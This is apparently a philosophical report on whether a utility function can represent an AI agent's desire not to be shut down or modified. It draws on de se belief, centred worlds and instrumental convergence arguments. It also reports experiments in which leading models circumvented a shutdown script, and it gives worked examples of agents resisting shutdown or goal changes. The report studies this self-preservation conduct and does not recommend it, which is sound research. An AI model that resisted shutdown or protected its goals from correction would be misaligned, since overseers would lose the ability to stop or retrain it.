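# Can a Utility Function Represent an Agent's Desire Not to Be Shut Down or Modified?

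## Possible worlds, utility functions and the ways of wanting to survive

In decision theory and much of AI theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it wants and believes. The standard model represents beliefs by probabilities and wants by a utility function, which assigns a number to each way things could turn out. The model covers both a person deciding whether to take an umbrella and a program playing chess, and it puts almost no limit on what the agent may care about. But desires about oneself, such as my desire not to be shut down or altered, fit the model awkwardly. A utility function in its usual form ranks possible worlds without marking any individual in them as the agent, so it is not obvious how it would represent the "I" in such a desire.

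Philosophers studied the same difficulty with beliefs long before anyone applied it to machines. It matters for machines because several theorists expect capable AI systems to resist shutdown, and what such a system would do depends on exactly what it wants when it "wants to survive".

### Worlds and numbers

A possible world is a complete way things could be, including all of history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* introduces the idea with the example of Anne at her desk. Her situation is part of larger ones, such as those of her house, her city and the solar system, and the situation that includes all the others is the actual world. If a distant star had never formed or a battle had gone the other way, there would have been a different all-inclusive situation. Each all-inclusive situation is a possible world, and each settles every detail, including who won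 every game of chess and when every machine shut down.

A claim corresponds to the set of possible worlds in which it is true. A utility function represents desire in a similar way, but with numbers instead of true and false. A *world utility function* assigns each possible world a number for how well it satisfies the agent, without marking anyone in that world as the agent.

Agents seldom know which world they are in, and their acts make some worlds likelier than others. Expected utility deals with this by weighting. For an act A, take each world w, multiply its utility U(w) by the probability that w is the result if the agent does A, and add everything up:

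$$EU(A) = \sum_{w} P_A(w)\,U(w)$$

The agent should choose the act with the highest total. In practice people group worlds into a few coarse outcomes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* does for a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but burdened with the umbrella is worth 5, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 and taking it yields 4, so the walker should leave it. The choice therefore depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between the utilities as well as their order. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so multiplying every utility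 by the same positive constant, or adding the same amount to each, changes no choice.

The formula doesn't require selfishness. A parent can prefer dying to letting a child die, and the formula handles that preference the same way it handles one about umbrellas. In *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, a post on the forum LessWrong, De Blanc (2009) points out that a utility function can take any feature of the imagined future as input, such as how many people there are or how many of them have ice cream cones. The agent does the calculation in its own mind, but that doesn't limit it to weighing its own future experiences. The utility function of an agent that expects to be switched off can therefore still rank what happens afterwards, even though the agent will experience none of it.

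### Shutdown, modification and why an agent would mind

Shutdown ends an agent's operation. Modification leaves something running but changes it, perhaps in its memory, skills or desires. An agent might mind one and not the other. Its desire to avoid either one might be final, meaning that the agent wants this for its own sake, or instrumental, meaning that the agent wants it as a means to something else. Most people want to live both for its own sake and so that they can do other things, such as finish a novel.

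The best-known argument about machines requires only an instrumental desire to survive. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. He treats protecting one's utility function from modification and self-protection as separate drives. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) illustrates self-protection with a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so an act that lets this happen has very low utility by its own values, and it will try to prevent it even though nobody gave it a wish to live. The case of modification is similar. If someone turns a book-loving agent into a book-burning one, the system still runs, but the future now goes badly by the values of the agent deciding today.

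The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the point with more qualifications in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that if an agent has a final goal that extends into the future, in many scenarios it could raise the chances of achieving that goal by being around later, which gives it an instrumental reason to survive. Even an agent designed to place no final value on its survival would still care about survival as a means "under a fairly wide range of conditions". Bostrom also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. We don't say that people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, although doing so serves nearly everybody's goals.

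He thought that keeping one's final goals is in a sense more fundamental than surviving. Humans see it differently because survival is usually one of our final goals. Software can switch bodies or make exact copies of itself, so if survival isn't one of an agent's final goals, it may have little reason to preserve a particular machine or running program, as long as something with the same goals continues to exist.

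Both writers list exceptions. An agent might delete a part of its utility function that takes too many resources to store. It might visibly adopt a desire to retaliate so that others believe its threats. Omohundro's oddest case is an agent that wants the utility function "stored inside of me" to equal zero for as much of the future as possible. Such an agent does best by overwriting its own values. He doubted that anybody would want to build this agent, and presumably he was right, but its specification already refers to the agent itself.

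These arguments are based on the structure of the model. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, call them "intuitively compelling" but primarily philosophical, which seems fair. They also rest on the premise, stated in the LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, that a sufficiently advanced AI will probably be the best entity to achieve its own goals. The chess robot, for example, resists shutdown because no one else will play its games.

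### A worked example with a successor

Suppose an operator is about to shut down an agent that has a task to finish. If the agent resists, the task gets finished with probability 0.9. If it allows the shutdown, the probability is 0.2, since someone else might still finish the task.

Two agents in this position could resist for different reasons. The first values only the task, so it assigns utility 1 to worlds in which the task is finished and 0 to all others. (With just two levels of value, any two numbers would work as long as the finished worlds get the higher one, because the zero point and the unit are arbitrary.) Its expected utility is 0.9 for resisting and 0.2 for allowing, so it resists. The second agent values only its own running. Assuming for simplicity that resistance always works, its expected utility is 1 for resisting and 0 for allowing, so it resists too. An observer who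 saw only that both agents resisted could not tell which one valued the task and which valued its own running.

Now add a successor, a newer system that will take over after the shutdown and finish the task with probability 0.95.

| | Resist | Allow, no successor | Allow, successor ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values only the task | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Values only its own running | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The task agent now allows the shutdown, since 0.95 is greater than 0.9. The other agent resists as before, because the successor's running doesn't count as its own. The clearest way to distinguish an instrumental desire to survive from a final one is to arrange for the goal to be better served without the agent and see whether it still resists shutdown.

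An agent can want both to finish its task and to keep running. Suppose it values the finished task at 1 and its own running at an additional λ. With the successor ready, resisting is worth 0.9 + λ and allowing is worth 0.95, so the agent resists whenever λ is greater than 0.05. A final desire to keep running therefore leads it to resist even if that desire is only slightly more than one twentieth as strong as its desire for the task. The exact threshold depends on the numbers chosen here, but the smaller the successor's advantage, the weaker the desire to keep running needs to be.

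The agents divide differently over modification. Suppose the operator proposes to leave the system on but rewrite its goals so that it drops the task. The task agent has much the same reason to resist this as it had to resist a shutdown with no successor. The agent that values only its own running may not mind at all, as long as the rewritten system still counts as the same agent.

### The shopper with the torn sack

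That last "it" was already in the example, where the second agent cares that *it* keeps running. This could mean more than one thing. The distinctions come from the philosophy of belief, and the standard introduction to them is a story that the philosopher John Perry told about himself.

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a tall supermarket counter, trying to find the shopper with the torn sack and tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with each lap. Finally Perry realised that he himself was the shopper he was trying to catch, and he stopped and rearranged the sack in his cart.

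Some belief of Perry's must have changed, or he would have kept walking. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but that belief is *de dicto*: it is the belief that some shopper of a certain description is making a mess, whoever that may be. Using a name doesn't help, because "John Perry is making a mess" explains why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which again contains "I". A more detailed description has the same problem, and it may also fail to fit him. Suppose he thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi, having forgotten that he had shaved and gone to the A & P instead. His belief that the philosopher of that description was making a mess would be false, but his new belief that he himself was making a mess would still be true.

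So perhaps the belief is directly about a particular man, without any description. Philosophers call this a *de re* belief. Perry imagines mirrors at the ends of the counter. He sees a man with a leaking sack, fails to recognise himself, points and says "he is making a mess". This is a true belief about John Perry, but instead of stopping, he would speed up to catch the man.

He stops because he thinks, "I am making a mess". A belief about oneself as oneself, which one expresses with "I", is called *de se*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) credits the term to the philosopher David Lewis. "Now" works similarly. A professor who has believed all morning that the meeting starts at noon can sit motionless at noon, and he gets up only when he thinks that it starts *now*.

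Perry's own remedy was to separate what a person believes from the state the person is in. Everyone who thinks "I am making a mess" in a supermarket is in the same state, which leads them to check their own carts, but each believes something about a different person. Cappelen and Dever denied that there was a problem to remedy, writing in 2013 that "the entire topic is an illusion". *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* quotes this line but firmly supports Perry. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) maintains that there are some in the sense he originally meant.

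His argument concerns belief, but the same three-way distinction applies to desire. An AI system in a building full of them might have the de dicto desire that the oldest system in the building keep running, whichever one that is. It might have a de re desire that the particular machine it sees on a monitor keep running, which may be itself even if it doesn't realise this. Or it might have the de se desire that *I* keep running. These desires lead to different behaviour. If the operator announces that the oldest system will be shut down at noon, an agent with the de dicto desire objects at once. An agent with only the de se desire has no such reason to object until it suspects that it is the oldest system. If it then learns that it is the second oldest, it loses that reason, while the de dicto agent keeps trying to protect the oldest system.

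A utility function over possible worlds can represent the de dicto desire by assigning high utility to worlds in which the oldest system keeps running. It can represent the de re desire almost as easily, since each world specifies what happens to every particular machine. The main question of this report is whether a function of worlds alone can also express the de se desire.

The replies disagree about whether a utility function can represent an agent's desire not to be shut down or modified. They also disagree about whether an agent that can rewrite its own values would keep a preference about itself, and about what "I" refers to in a system that people can copy.

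- A utility function over ordinary worlds is enough, and an agent's concern for its survival is one more concern about how the world goes.
- Wanting to survive requires centred worlds, in which a world comes with a marked individual and a time, so that utility can depend on who and when one is.
- Utility belongs on the agent's own history, the sequence of its observations and actions, and not on worlds at all.
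- Designers can settle the matter in the specification, either by letting the utility function refer to the agent or by removing the agent's stake in whether it is shut down.

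## The view that a utility function over ordinary worlds is enough

### A name in place of "I"

The simplest way to build a desire for survival into a world utility function is to write a name where a person would say "I". Suppose the agent is a system with the name S-17. Each possible world settles on which days S-17 runs, so the function can reward those days directly:

$$U(w) = T(w) + \lambda R(w)$$

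Here T(w) measures how well S-17's task goes in world w, and R(w) counts the days on which S-17 runs. As in the successor example, λ is the weight of the agent's final desire to keep running, here applied to each day. If λ were negative, the agent would have a final desire to stop. The formula doesn't mark S-17 as the agent, so another system, S-18, could have the same utility function. S-18 would then also try to keep S-17 running.

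In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow represents the desires of a hypothetical superintelligent agent, Sia, as a function from worlds to numbers. If Sia's only goal is to die, the function gives its highest numbers to worlds in which Sia dies. If Sia cares whether its own desires change, the function gives different numbers to worlds in which they change and worlds in which they don't. Gallow doesn't need to mark which individual in each world is Sia.

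Suppose an agent named S-17 wants S-17 to keep running but has forgotten its own name. If the operator announces that S-17 will be shut off at noon, the agent can't tell whether refusing the command that arrives at console 3 will help. A defender of world utility functions can treat this as ordinary uncertainty about consequences. If the agent thinks it 50 per cent likely that console 3 controls S-17, then it gives refusing the command an even chance of protecting S-17, and the expected utility formula weighs that chance like any other. Learning its own name would then change the agent's probabilities but not its utility function. Gallow doesn't discuss this reply, but his model allows it.

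A designer who doesn't want to rely on names can use a description instead, such as "the system that ran on rack 12 on 1 March". The description must fit exactly one system in every world that matters, so it fails if one of those worlds contains exact duplicates of the system.

### Superman in the supermarket

Perry's story about the torn sack seems to show that a name can't replace "I", since he could have believed that John Perry was making a mess and still kept pushing his cart. Sceptics about the de se reply that this is an instance of Gottlob Frege's puzzle, which isn't specific to "I". A rational person can believe that Hesperus, the evening star, is bright without believing that Phosphorus, the morning star, is bright, although both are the planet Venus.

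Ninan's *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?* quotes Cappelen and Dever's retelling of the supermarket story with Superman in it. A shopper pushes a cart down the aisle, looking for Clark Kent to tell him that he is making a mess. The shopper keeps passing Superman. When the shopper finally realises that Superman is Clark Kent, the shopper stops searching and tells Superman to clean up. A new belief changed what the shopper did, as in Perry's case, but this belief was about somebody else. The general lesson, as Morgan (2023) attributes it to the sceptics, is that swapping two names for the same thing in an explanation of action can make the explanation false.

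This line of criticism is older than Cappelen and Dever's book. In their review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Understanding 'I'*, they credit an early and powerful version to a 1990 paper by Ruth Millikan. Ofra Magidor continued it in *The Myth of the De Se* (2015). Her main target, she explained in *Stockholm Philosophy Colloquium*, is Lewis's claim that beliefs about oneself require moving from possible worlds to centred worlds. If she is right, Lewis's argument gives no reason to centre a utility function either, though she writes about attitudes in general, not utility functions.

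An agent may still need first-person thoughts to act. Stokke calls that claim Essentialism and separates it from Exceptionalism, the claim that such thoughts force a change in the orthodox account of attitudes. Only Exceptionalism directly threatens the world utility function, but Cappelen and Dever reject both claims. According to a review of their book *The Inessential Indexical* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they propose that a person has an inventory of actions they can perform, and acts if the content of an intention matches an item in it. Pressing a button on a fax machine requires representing where the button is, but it doesn't require representing oneself.

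The model fits software rather well. S-17 can compute that worlds in which S-17 refuses the command score highest, and pass "S-17 refuses" to a controller that carries out any instruction beginning with "S-17". No step of the computation contains an "I". The engineer who wired the controller to the right machine has done the work that "I" does in a person. (This application to software goes beyond what the review reports.)

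The reviewer objects that finding the button takes a sense of its direction and distance from one's own body. The reviewer also thinks that deliberation, which the book doesn't discuss, requires the first person, because when Margo decides to play tennis, she intends her own playing, and it would be strange for her to intend somebody else's. Perry took the failure of substitution as a symptom of the part that "I" beliefs play in producing action, not as a premise of his argument. In *Revisiting the Essential Indexical* (2020), he likewise argues that many critics confuse the failure of substitution with the separate issue of what a belief does in a person's thinking.

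I find Ninan's reply the best of these, because it grants the sceptics nearly all their examples.

Philosophers expect the content of an attitude to help explain what a person does and to settle whether two people agree. Ninan extends agreement to desires. If two people both want Elizabeth Warren to run for president, for example, they agree on how they would like things to be. Ninan claims that no single content can serve both purposes for de se attitudes.

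For example, suppose two machines, S-17 and S-18, share a power supply that can keep only one of them on. Each has the desire it would express as "I want to keep running", so each grabs the supply. If they have the same desire, that explains why they behave alike, but it also implies that they agree, which they don't. If S-17 wants S-17 to run and S-18 wants S-18 to run, that explains the conflict, but then no shared desire explains why they behave alike. The Superman story has no such conflict, because two shoppers who both want Clark Kent to clean up, and who both know that he is Superman, agree and also do the same thing.

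A defender of world utility functions can answer that a utility function explains behaviour only together with the agent's probabilities and available acts. Suppose both machines want S-17 to run. S-17 holds on to the supply and S-18 lets go of it because they are able to do different things. This seems a good answer as long as each machine knows which one it is, or lacks only a fact about the world that would tell it.

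This argument doesn't obviously cover Lewis's case of two gods who know every fact about their world except, apparently, which of the two they are. Sceptics classify it as another Frege case. Ninan points out that even if they are right, the case might show that contents are not sets of possible worlds. So a utility function over worlds could be inadequate even if "I" poses no special problem, because the sceptics' own solution to Frege's puzzle may need contents that draw finer distinctions than sets of worlds can.

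### Survival as a means

An agent may protect itself without having any desire about itself. A chess robot, for example, may resist being switched off only because it can't play chess while it is off. If nearly any goal gave an agent such a reason, a theorist could predict resistance to shutdown without using a utility function that refers to the agent itself.

Gallow tested this idea by supposing that nobody knows what Sia wants. There are finitely many worlds, and each one includes, among other things, the choice Sia makes. A function D represents Sia's desires by giving each world a number, and Gallow draws D at random under three conditions. First, every world has the same expected value, μ. Second, each world's value is distributed symmetrically around μ, so it is as likely to be at least μ + x as at most μ − x. Third, the values of different worlds are independent.

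He then proves that for any two acts A and B, random desires are just as likely to make A better than B as to make B better than A. The difference between the two expected utilities is

$$EU(A) - EU(B) = \sum_w \big(P_A(w) - P_B(w)\big)\,D(w)$$

Take any D that makes this difference positive, and reflect it around μ by replacing each D(w) with 2μ − D(w). The probabilities for each act add up to 1, so the constant 2μ cancels out, and the difference keeps its size but changes sign. The three conditions make the reflected function exactly as likely as the original. Every function that favours A therefore has an equally likely partner that favours B. (Gallow's own proof uses a more technical tool, characteristic functions, but the reflection gives the same result.)

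Now let A be staying on and B be shutting down, with nothing left to decide afterwards. Sia is 50 per cent likely to prefer each, even if staying on would help it finish a task. A random utility function is as likely to rank the task's failure above its success as below it, and as likely to rank Sia's death above its survival as below it.

Later choices can tip this balance in favour of keeping one's desires. Gallow imagines that Sia will choose between two prizes, a and b, and can first decide whether to change its desires. The changed desires would prefer a, so Sia can reach only three worlds: keeping its desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, and changing them and getting a. Sia changes its desires only if the third world scores higher than both others. Gallow concludes that Sia is more than 50 per cent likely to keep its desires. If all the values also come from the same distribution,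 the probability is exactly two thirds, since each of the three worlds is equally likely to score highest.

The same reasoning gives Sia a bias towards acts that leave more choices open. This sometimes favours survival. If staying on leads to a free choice among three futures and shutting down leads to only one, the same arithmetic gives a probability of three quarters that Sia stays on. But the bias can also favour risking death, as it does in a game of Russian roulette that Gallow describes. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or take a 1-in-6 risk of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. If the game has at most five rounds, Sia has six possible plans, and only one of them starts with the safe option. If Sia is equally likely to adopt any plan, it will probably start by risking its life. So Gallow finds a bias towards preserving desires but none towards survival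 as such.

These results assume that desires are drawn at random from every possible function. Gallow grants that assumption for the sake of argument, but he calls it a fair concern that training a system for a task would make a desire to do that task more likely than other desires.

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends more of the original argument. He also draws utility functions at random, but he requires only that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no utility function is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. He measures an agent's power by the set of lotteries it can choose from, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. If one option offers every lottery that another offers and some others, a random agent is more likely to take it, because the agent can't do worse with the larger set and some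 utility functions make one of the extra lotteries the best.

A destroyed agent can't act, so it faces a single lottery. A surviving agent could get roughly that lottery by doing nothing, and it usually has others to choose from. If these extra lotteries extend the set of options in every direction, nearly every random agent prefers to survive and will accept at least some small risk to do so.

Much of the apparent disagreement between Tarsney and Gallow about survival comes from what each counts as an outcome, though neither of them says this. Tarsney supposes that being dead and being alive but idle can lead to the same outcomes. Gallow's worlds include Sia's choices, so a world where Sia dies always differs from one where it survives and does nothing, and a random utility function may strongly favour either. Gallow's random desires therefore include final desires about Sia's own survival,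 half for it and half against. Without those desires, survival looks much more like a means to most ends. So even the instrumental argument requires us to ask what an agent wants for itself.

Tarsney acknowledges limits to what his result can predict. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither option's set of lotteries contains the other's. He also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict what random agents choose. For example, with four possible outcomes, one option might let the agent eliminate any one outcome and get each of the others with probability 1/3. A second might let it raise any one outcome to probability 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that finds three outcomes perfect and one terrible gets an expected utility of 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second, so it chooses the first. An agent that finds one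 outcome perfect and three terrible gets 1/3 and 1/2, so it chooses the second. Tarsney expects power to be a better guide when an agent has a real chance of nearly absolute power, because such power is better according to almost every utility function.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the informal defences nor the theorems establish a claim strong enough to support the argument for existential risk. In a companion paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he adds that an agent may have many goals, and survival might serve one of them but conflict with another, such as respect for human preferences. Showing that survival serves one goal therefore doesn't show that it serves the whole set.

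Thorstad makes a similar objection to a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Thornley showed that, under six conditions, an agent will reliably act to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed. Thorstad argues that a human's request to shut down may change what the agent prefers, because the request is evidence that continuing may be disastrous and the agent may also care about obeying it. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something it has found on a walk, but prefers to drop it when told to. A utility function over worlds can easily represent this preference, since worlds differ in what people asked for as well as in what the agent did.

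Thorstad also disputes a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who assume that every reward function compatible with an agent's training is equally likely. For any reward function that favours shutdown in a new situation, they swap the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. If the agent cares enough about the distant future, the swapped function favours staying on, and if there are many such states, shutdown becomes unlikely. Thorstad objects that training does carry over to new cases. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. This seems right about current systems, and it limits what we can learn about them from Gallow's and Tarsney's random agents.

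Thorstad reviews some direct evidence about models. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to comply cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when they explained either how to comply or that a more capable system would replace the model. The replacement case is close to the test with a successor, and the result fits an instrumental desire better than a final one, although a system that follows clear instructions would behave the same way.

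*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats the philosophical criticism as a reason to seek more evidence rather than to dismiss the worry. It examines versions of the language model OLMo-3, using a second model to judge whether their answers show this kind of instrumental reasoning. The resulting scores can show that a model writes about preserving itself, but not whether it would want self-preservation for its own sake.

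### A utility function that mentions itself

A world utility function can represent a desire not to be modified in much the same way as a desire to survive. The function could reward worlds in which the utility program that S-17 had on Monday is still there on Friday. That works for whatever program S-17 has on Monday, but a designer might want a more specific function U that rewards worlds in which S-17 still maximises U. This looks circular because U appears in its own definition.

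Programs can avoid this circularity with a standard construction from computability theory, which goes back to the logician Stephen Kleene. None of the works above applies it to a desire not to be modified, so this application extends them. Assume that a finite text can describe each world. Start with an ordinary program F(x, w), which returns 1 if the text x is still S-17's utility program at the end of world w, and 0 otherwise. Let fix(p, x) be an operation that takes a two-input program p and, without running anything, writes the text of a new program that does what p does when its first input is x.

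Now let q be the program that, given x and w, computes F(fix(x, x), w). Give q its own text as its first input, and call the resulting program e, so that e = fix(q, q). Then

$$e(w) = q(q, w) = F(\mathrm{fix}(q,q), w) = F(e, w)$$

So e returns 1 exactly when S-17's utility program is still e. The program e contains instructions for writing out its own text instead of a complete copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on.

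The construction protects the text of e, which is not quite what the designer wanted. If engineers replaced e with a faster program that gave the same numbers, e would score the change as a loss. No general method can decide whether two programs always give the same answers, so the designer can't just write e to accept every equivalent replacement. Someone could also leave e untouched and alter the part of S-17 that acts on it, unless F checks that part too. Wei Dai compared three designs on the separate question of whether an agent able to rewrite itself would keep such a preference.

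### More functions than worlds

This approach reaches its limit when a world has to specify exactly which utility function the agent has. With three worlds and only the values 0 and 1, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible utility functions. If the agent has one utility function in each world, at least five of the eight are not its function in any world.

Adding worlds doesn't help. Write $U_w$ for the agent's utility function in world w, and define a new function V by giving each world the opposite of the value that $U_w$ gives it:

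$$V(w) = 1 - U_w(w)$$

For every world w, V differs from $U_w$, the agent's function in w, because the two assign different values to w. So the agent doesn't have V in any world. This is Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, and it works for infinitely many worlds as well as for three. Allowing values other than 0 and 1 only adds more functions. If the agent might have any function from worlds to numbers, then the world alone doesn't determine which one it has.

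A utility function over ordinary worlds can still represent the desire not to be modified, because it only has to distinguish worlds in which S-17 still has U from all the others. Gallow's example with the two prizes uses only "kept" and "changed". Such a function cannot represent a more discriminating desire that ranks every possible replacement for U by how bad it would be.

David Kaplan raised a parallel problem for possible-worlds semantics, in which a proposition is a set of worlds. For any proposition, it seems that someone could be thinking it and no other at a given moment. That would require at least one world for each proposition, but there are more sets of worlds than worlds. Lewis replied that most of those sets are not possible contents of anyone's thought. Kaplan's argument is about propositions, and applying it to utility functions extends it. Lewis's reply still applies, because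 an agent has to store its utility function somehow and couldn't store most utility functions.

For software, this naturally restricts the functions to computable ones, those that some program can calculate. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so one can list them all, shortest first and alphabetically within each length. With infinitely many worlds, each program can then be assigned a separate world, which removes the counting problem.

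One can still try to write V as a program that looks up the agent's utility program in w, runs it on w, and reverses the answer. Since V is now a program, there is a world where the agent's utility program is V itself. To evaluate that world, V must first run itself on the same world, so it never finishes. This removes the contradiction, but some programs on the list never return a number, and no general test can identify them all. A designer could instead require every utility program to answer within a fixed time. That rule would exclude V, because V may have to run a program that uses all of that time and then still reverse the answer.

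## The view that wanting to survive requires centred worlds

S-17 can use a name or description to protect itself only if it can work out that the name or description refers to it. Usually that means learning more facts about the world, such as which console controls which machine. David Lewis argued that someone could know all such facts and still not know which individual he is. If so, a utility function that takes only worlds as input leaves out part of what an agent wants when it wants to survive.

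### The god on the tallest mountain

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagined two gods who know exactly which possible world they inhabit. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Perhaps, Lewis suggests, they see every part of their world equally well, so they can't tell from the view where they are standing. If one of them found out that he was on the tallest mountain, he would learn something, but he would not rule out any world, because he had already ruled out all but one.

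Someone might object that the god doesn't know which world is his, because there may be a second world just like the first except that the gods have traded places, and he can't tell the two apart. Lewis grants the second world for the sake of argument and lets the god know that he isn't in it. The first world still has two mountains, and for all the god knows he could be on either. Sceptics about the de se still treat the case as another Frege puzzle, but they can't attribute the god's ignorance to a missing fact about the world.

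Lewis concluded that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself, and that not every belief can be represented by a set of worlds. He takes a property to be the set of all possible individuals that have it, in whatever world they live. The god who finds out that he lives on the tallest mountain ascribes to himself the property of living there, which the other god lacks.

Ordinary factual beliefs fit the same pattern. Someone who believes that a certain glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to himself the property of inhabiting a world where it does. Everyone in such a world has that property, and no one in any other world has it. The philosopher Andy Egan calls such properties "boring", because they never distinguish between two inhabitants of the same world. Every set of worlds corresponds to one boring property, so Lewis's theory covers everything the older theory covered. It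 adds the properties that some inhabitants of a world have and others lack.

Lewis makes the same claim about desire. He supposes that the two gods want to live only in the world they are in, and that neither cares which god he is. If one of them came to want to be the god with the manna, he would want more than before, but he would still want the same world.

The desire not to be shut down is a desire to have a property. If an operator shuts down half of the machines in a building, only the other half have the property of not being shut down. A machine that wants this property wants to be one of the machines still running, and knowing that there are such machines doesn't satisfy that desire.

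### A number for each place in a world

Lewis found nearly the same idea in the work of W. V. Quine, who had considered a cat that a dog is chasing towards a roof. Some possible worlds contain two such cats, one that has reached safety and one that the dog has caught. It isn't clear whether he should want such a world or fear it. Quine suggested marking a point in each world, and for cats he chose the centre of gravity of the pineal gland. The cat then wants the worlds marked at a cat on a roof and fears those marked at a cat in a dog's jaws. (Quine himself ended up preferring a different theory.)

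In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga writes a *centred world* as a triple (w, i, t), which picks out a world w, an individual i who exists in w, and a time t. Each triple describes a complete predicament. A *centred utility function* u assigns a number u(w, i, t) to each predicament.

Lewis asked what happens to decision theory once desires are centred, and answered "very little". Probabilities and utilities now belong to centred worlds, and the rule for combining them stays the same:

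$$EU(A) = \sum_{(w,i,t)} P_A(w,i,t)\,u(w,i,t)$$

Here P_A(w, i, t) is the agent's probability, if it does A, that w is the actual world and that it is i at time t. The probabilities therefore include *self-locating credence*, the agent's degree of belief about who it is and what time it is.

Lewis tried the rule on Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac Perry had invented. Lingens is lost in a library and has learned from his reading that there are two lost amnesiacs, one at Stanford and one in the Widener library at Harvard. The way out is down at Stanford and up at Widener. Lingens knows that he is one of the two, but not which.

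| What the two amnesiacs do | Outcome if he is at Stanford | Outcome if he is at Widener |
|---|---|---|
| Both go down | Gets out | Stays lost |
| Both go up | Stays lost | Gets out |
| Stanford goes down, Widener goes up | Gets out | Gets out |
| Stanford goes up, Widener goes down | Stays lost | Stays lost |

Each row is one sort of world. In the first two rows, the outcome for Lingens depends on who he is in that world, so a single number for the world can't measure how well he does. The centred rule avoids this problem. If his credence in being at Stanford is p and getting out is worth 1, going down is worth p and going up is worth 1 − p.

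Guillot (2013), in *The Limits of Selflessness*, objects that theories of this kind rely on an unexplained notion of a "centre". A thin notion can't explain what is special about first-person thought, while a rich one assumes much of what it was supposed to explain. The thin notion seems to be enough for choosing acts, since the utility calculation needs only a label that the assigned number can depend on. The label doesn't determine which later system counts as *i* surviving, which is a separate question about what "I" refers to in software.

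### Two copies and one deletion

Suppose two copies of a program, A and B, run in identical rooms. Each knows every fact about the world, including that the operator will delete A at noon and keep B, but neither knows which copy it is. Let u be 1 for survival and 0 for deletion, so that u(w, A, t) = 0 and u(w, B, t) = 1. If each copy assigns equal probability to being A and being B, its expected utility is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

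Then one of them learns "I am A". This rules out no world, because there was only one world left. That copy's expected utility still falls from 0.5 to 0, and if the other copy learns "I am B", its expected utility rises to 1. With a world utility function U, the expected utility is U(w) both before and after the news. This is true for every U, even one that rewards the survival of A by name. A copy with such a function already knew that A would be deleted, so learning that it is A doesn't lower its expected utility.

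The figure of 0.5 comes from a principle Elga defends, that two centred worlds deserve equal credence if they belong to the same possible world and the predicaments feel exactly alike from the inside. His main example is Dr Evil, who is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon. A message informs him that the Philosophy Defense Force has put an exact duplicate of him in a replica of the base, and that it will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. The threat is only to the duplicate, but Dr Evil knows that the duplicate is reading the same message with the same apparent memories. Elga concludes that Dr Evil should be exactly as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr Evil. A selfish man who reasons this way would surrender. An agent whose world utility function depended only on how Dr Evil fares, identified by name, would refuse, because only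 the duplicate would be tortured.

Elga's argument for equal credence uses a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him whichever way it lands. Elga makes three claims about Al's credence in heads when he wakes. It should be 0.1. It should stay at 0.1 if he learns that he is Al, since the duplication happens in the same way on heads and tails. It should also be 0.1 if he learns only that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

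The second and third claims together imply that, given tails, he is equally likely to be Al or the duplicate. His credence in tails is 0.9, so each possibility gets 0.45. By the second claim, his credence in "heads, and I am Al" is then 0.05, because 0.05 is a tenth of 0.05 + 0.45. That leaves 0.05 for "heads, and I am the duplicate". Al's credence in being Al is therefore 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5.

To support the third claim, which is the controversial one, Elga imagines that the researchers let only Al wake up if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Whoever wakes then knows exactly what the third claim describes and, in Elga's view, has no new evidence about the coin. An objector could say that Al should trust his memories of being Al and become sure of heads. But Al knows that if the coin had landed tails, the duplicate would have woken with the same memories and been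 misled by them.

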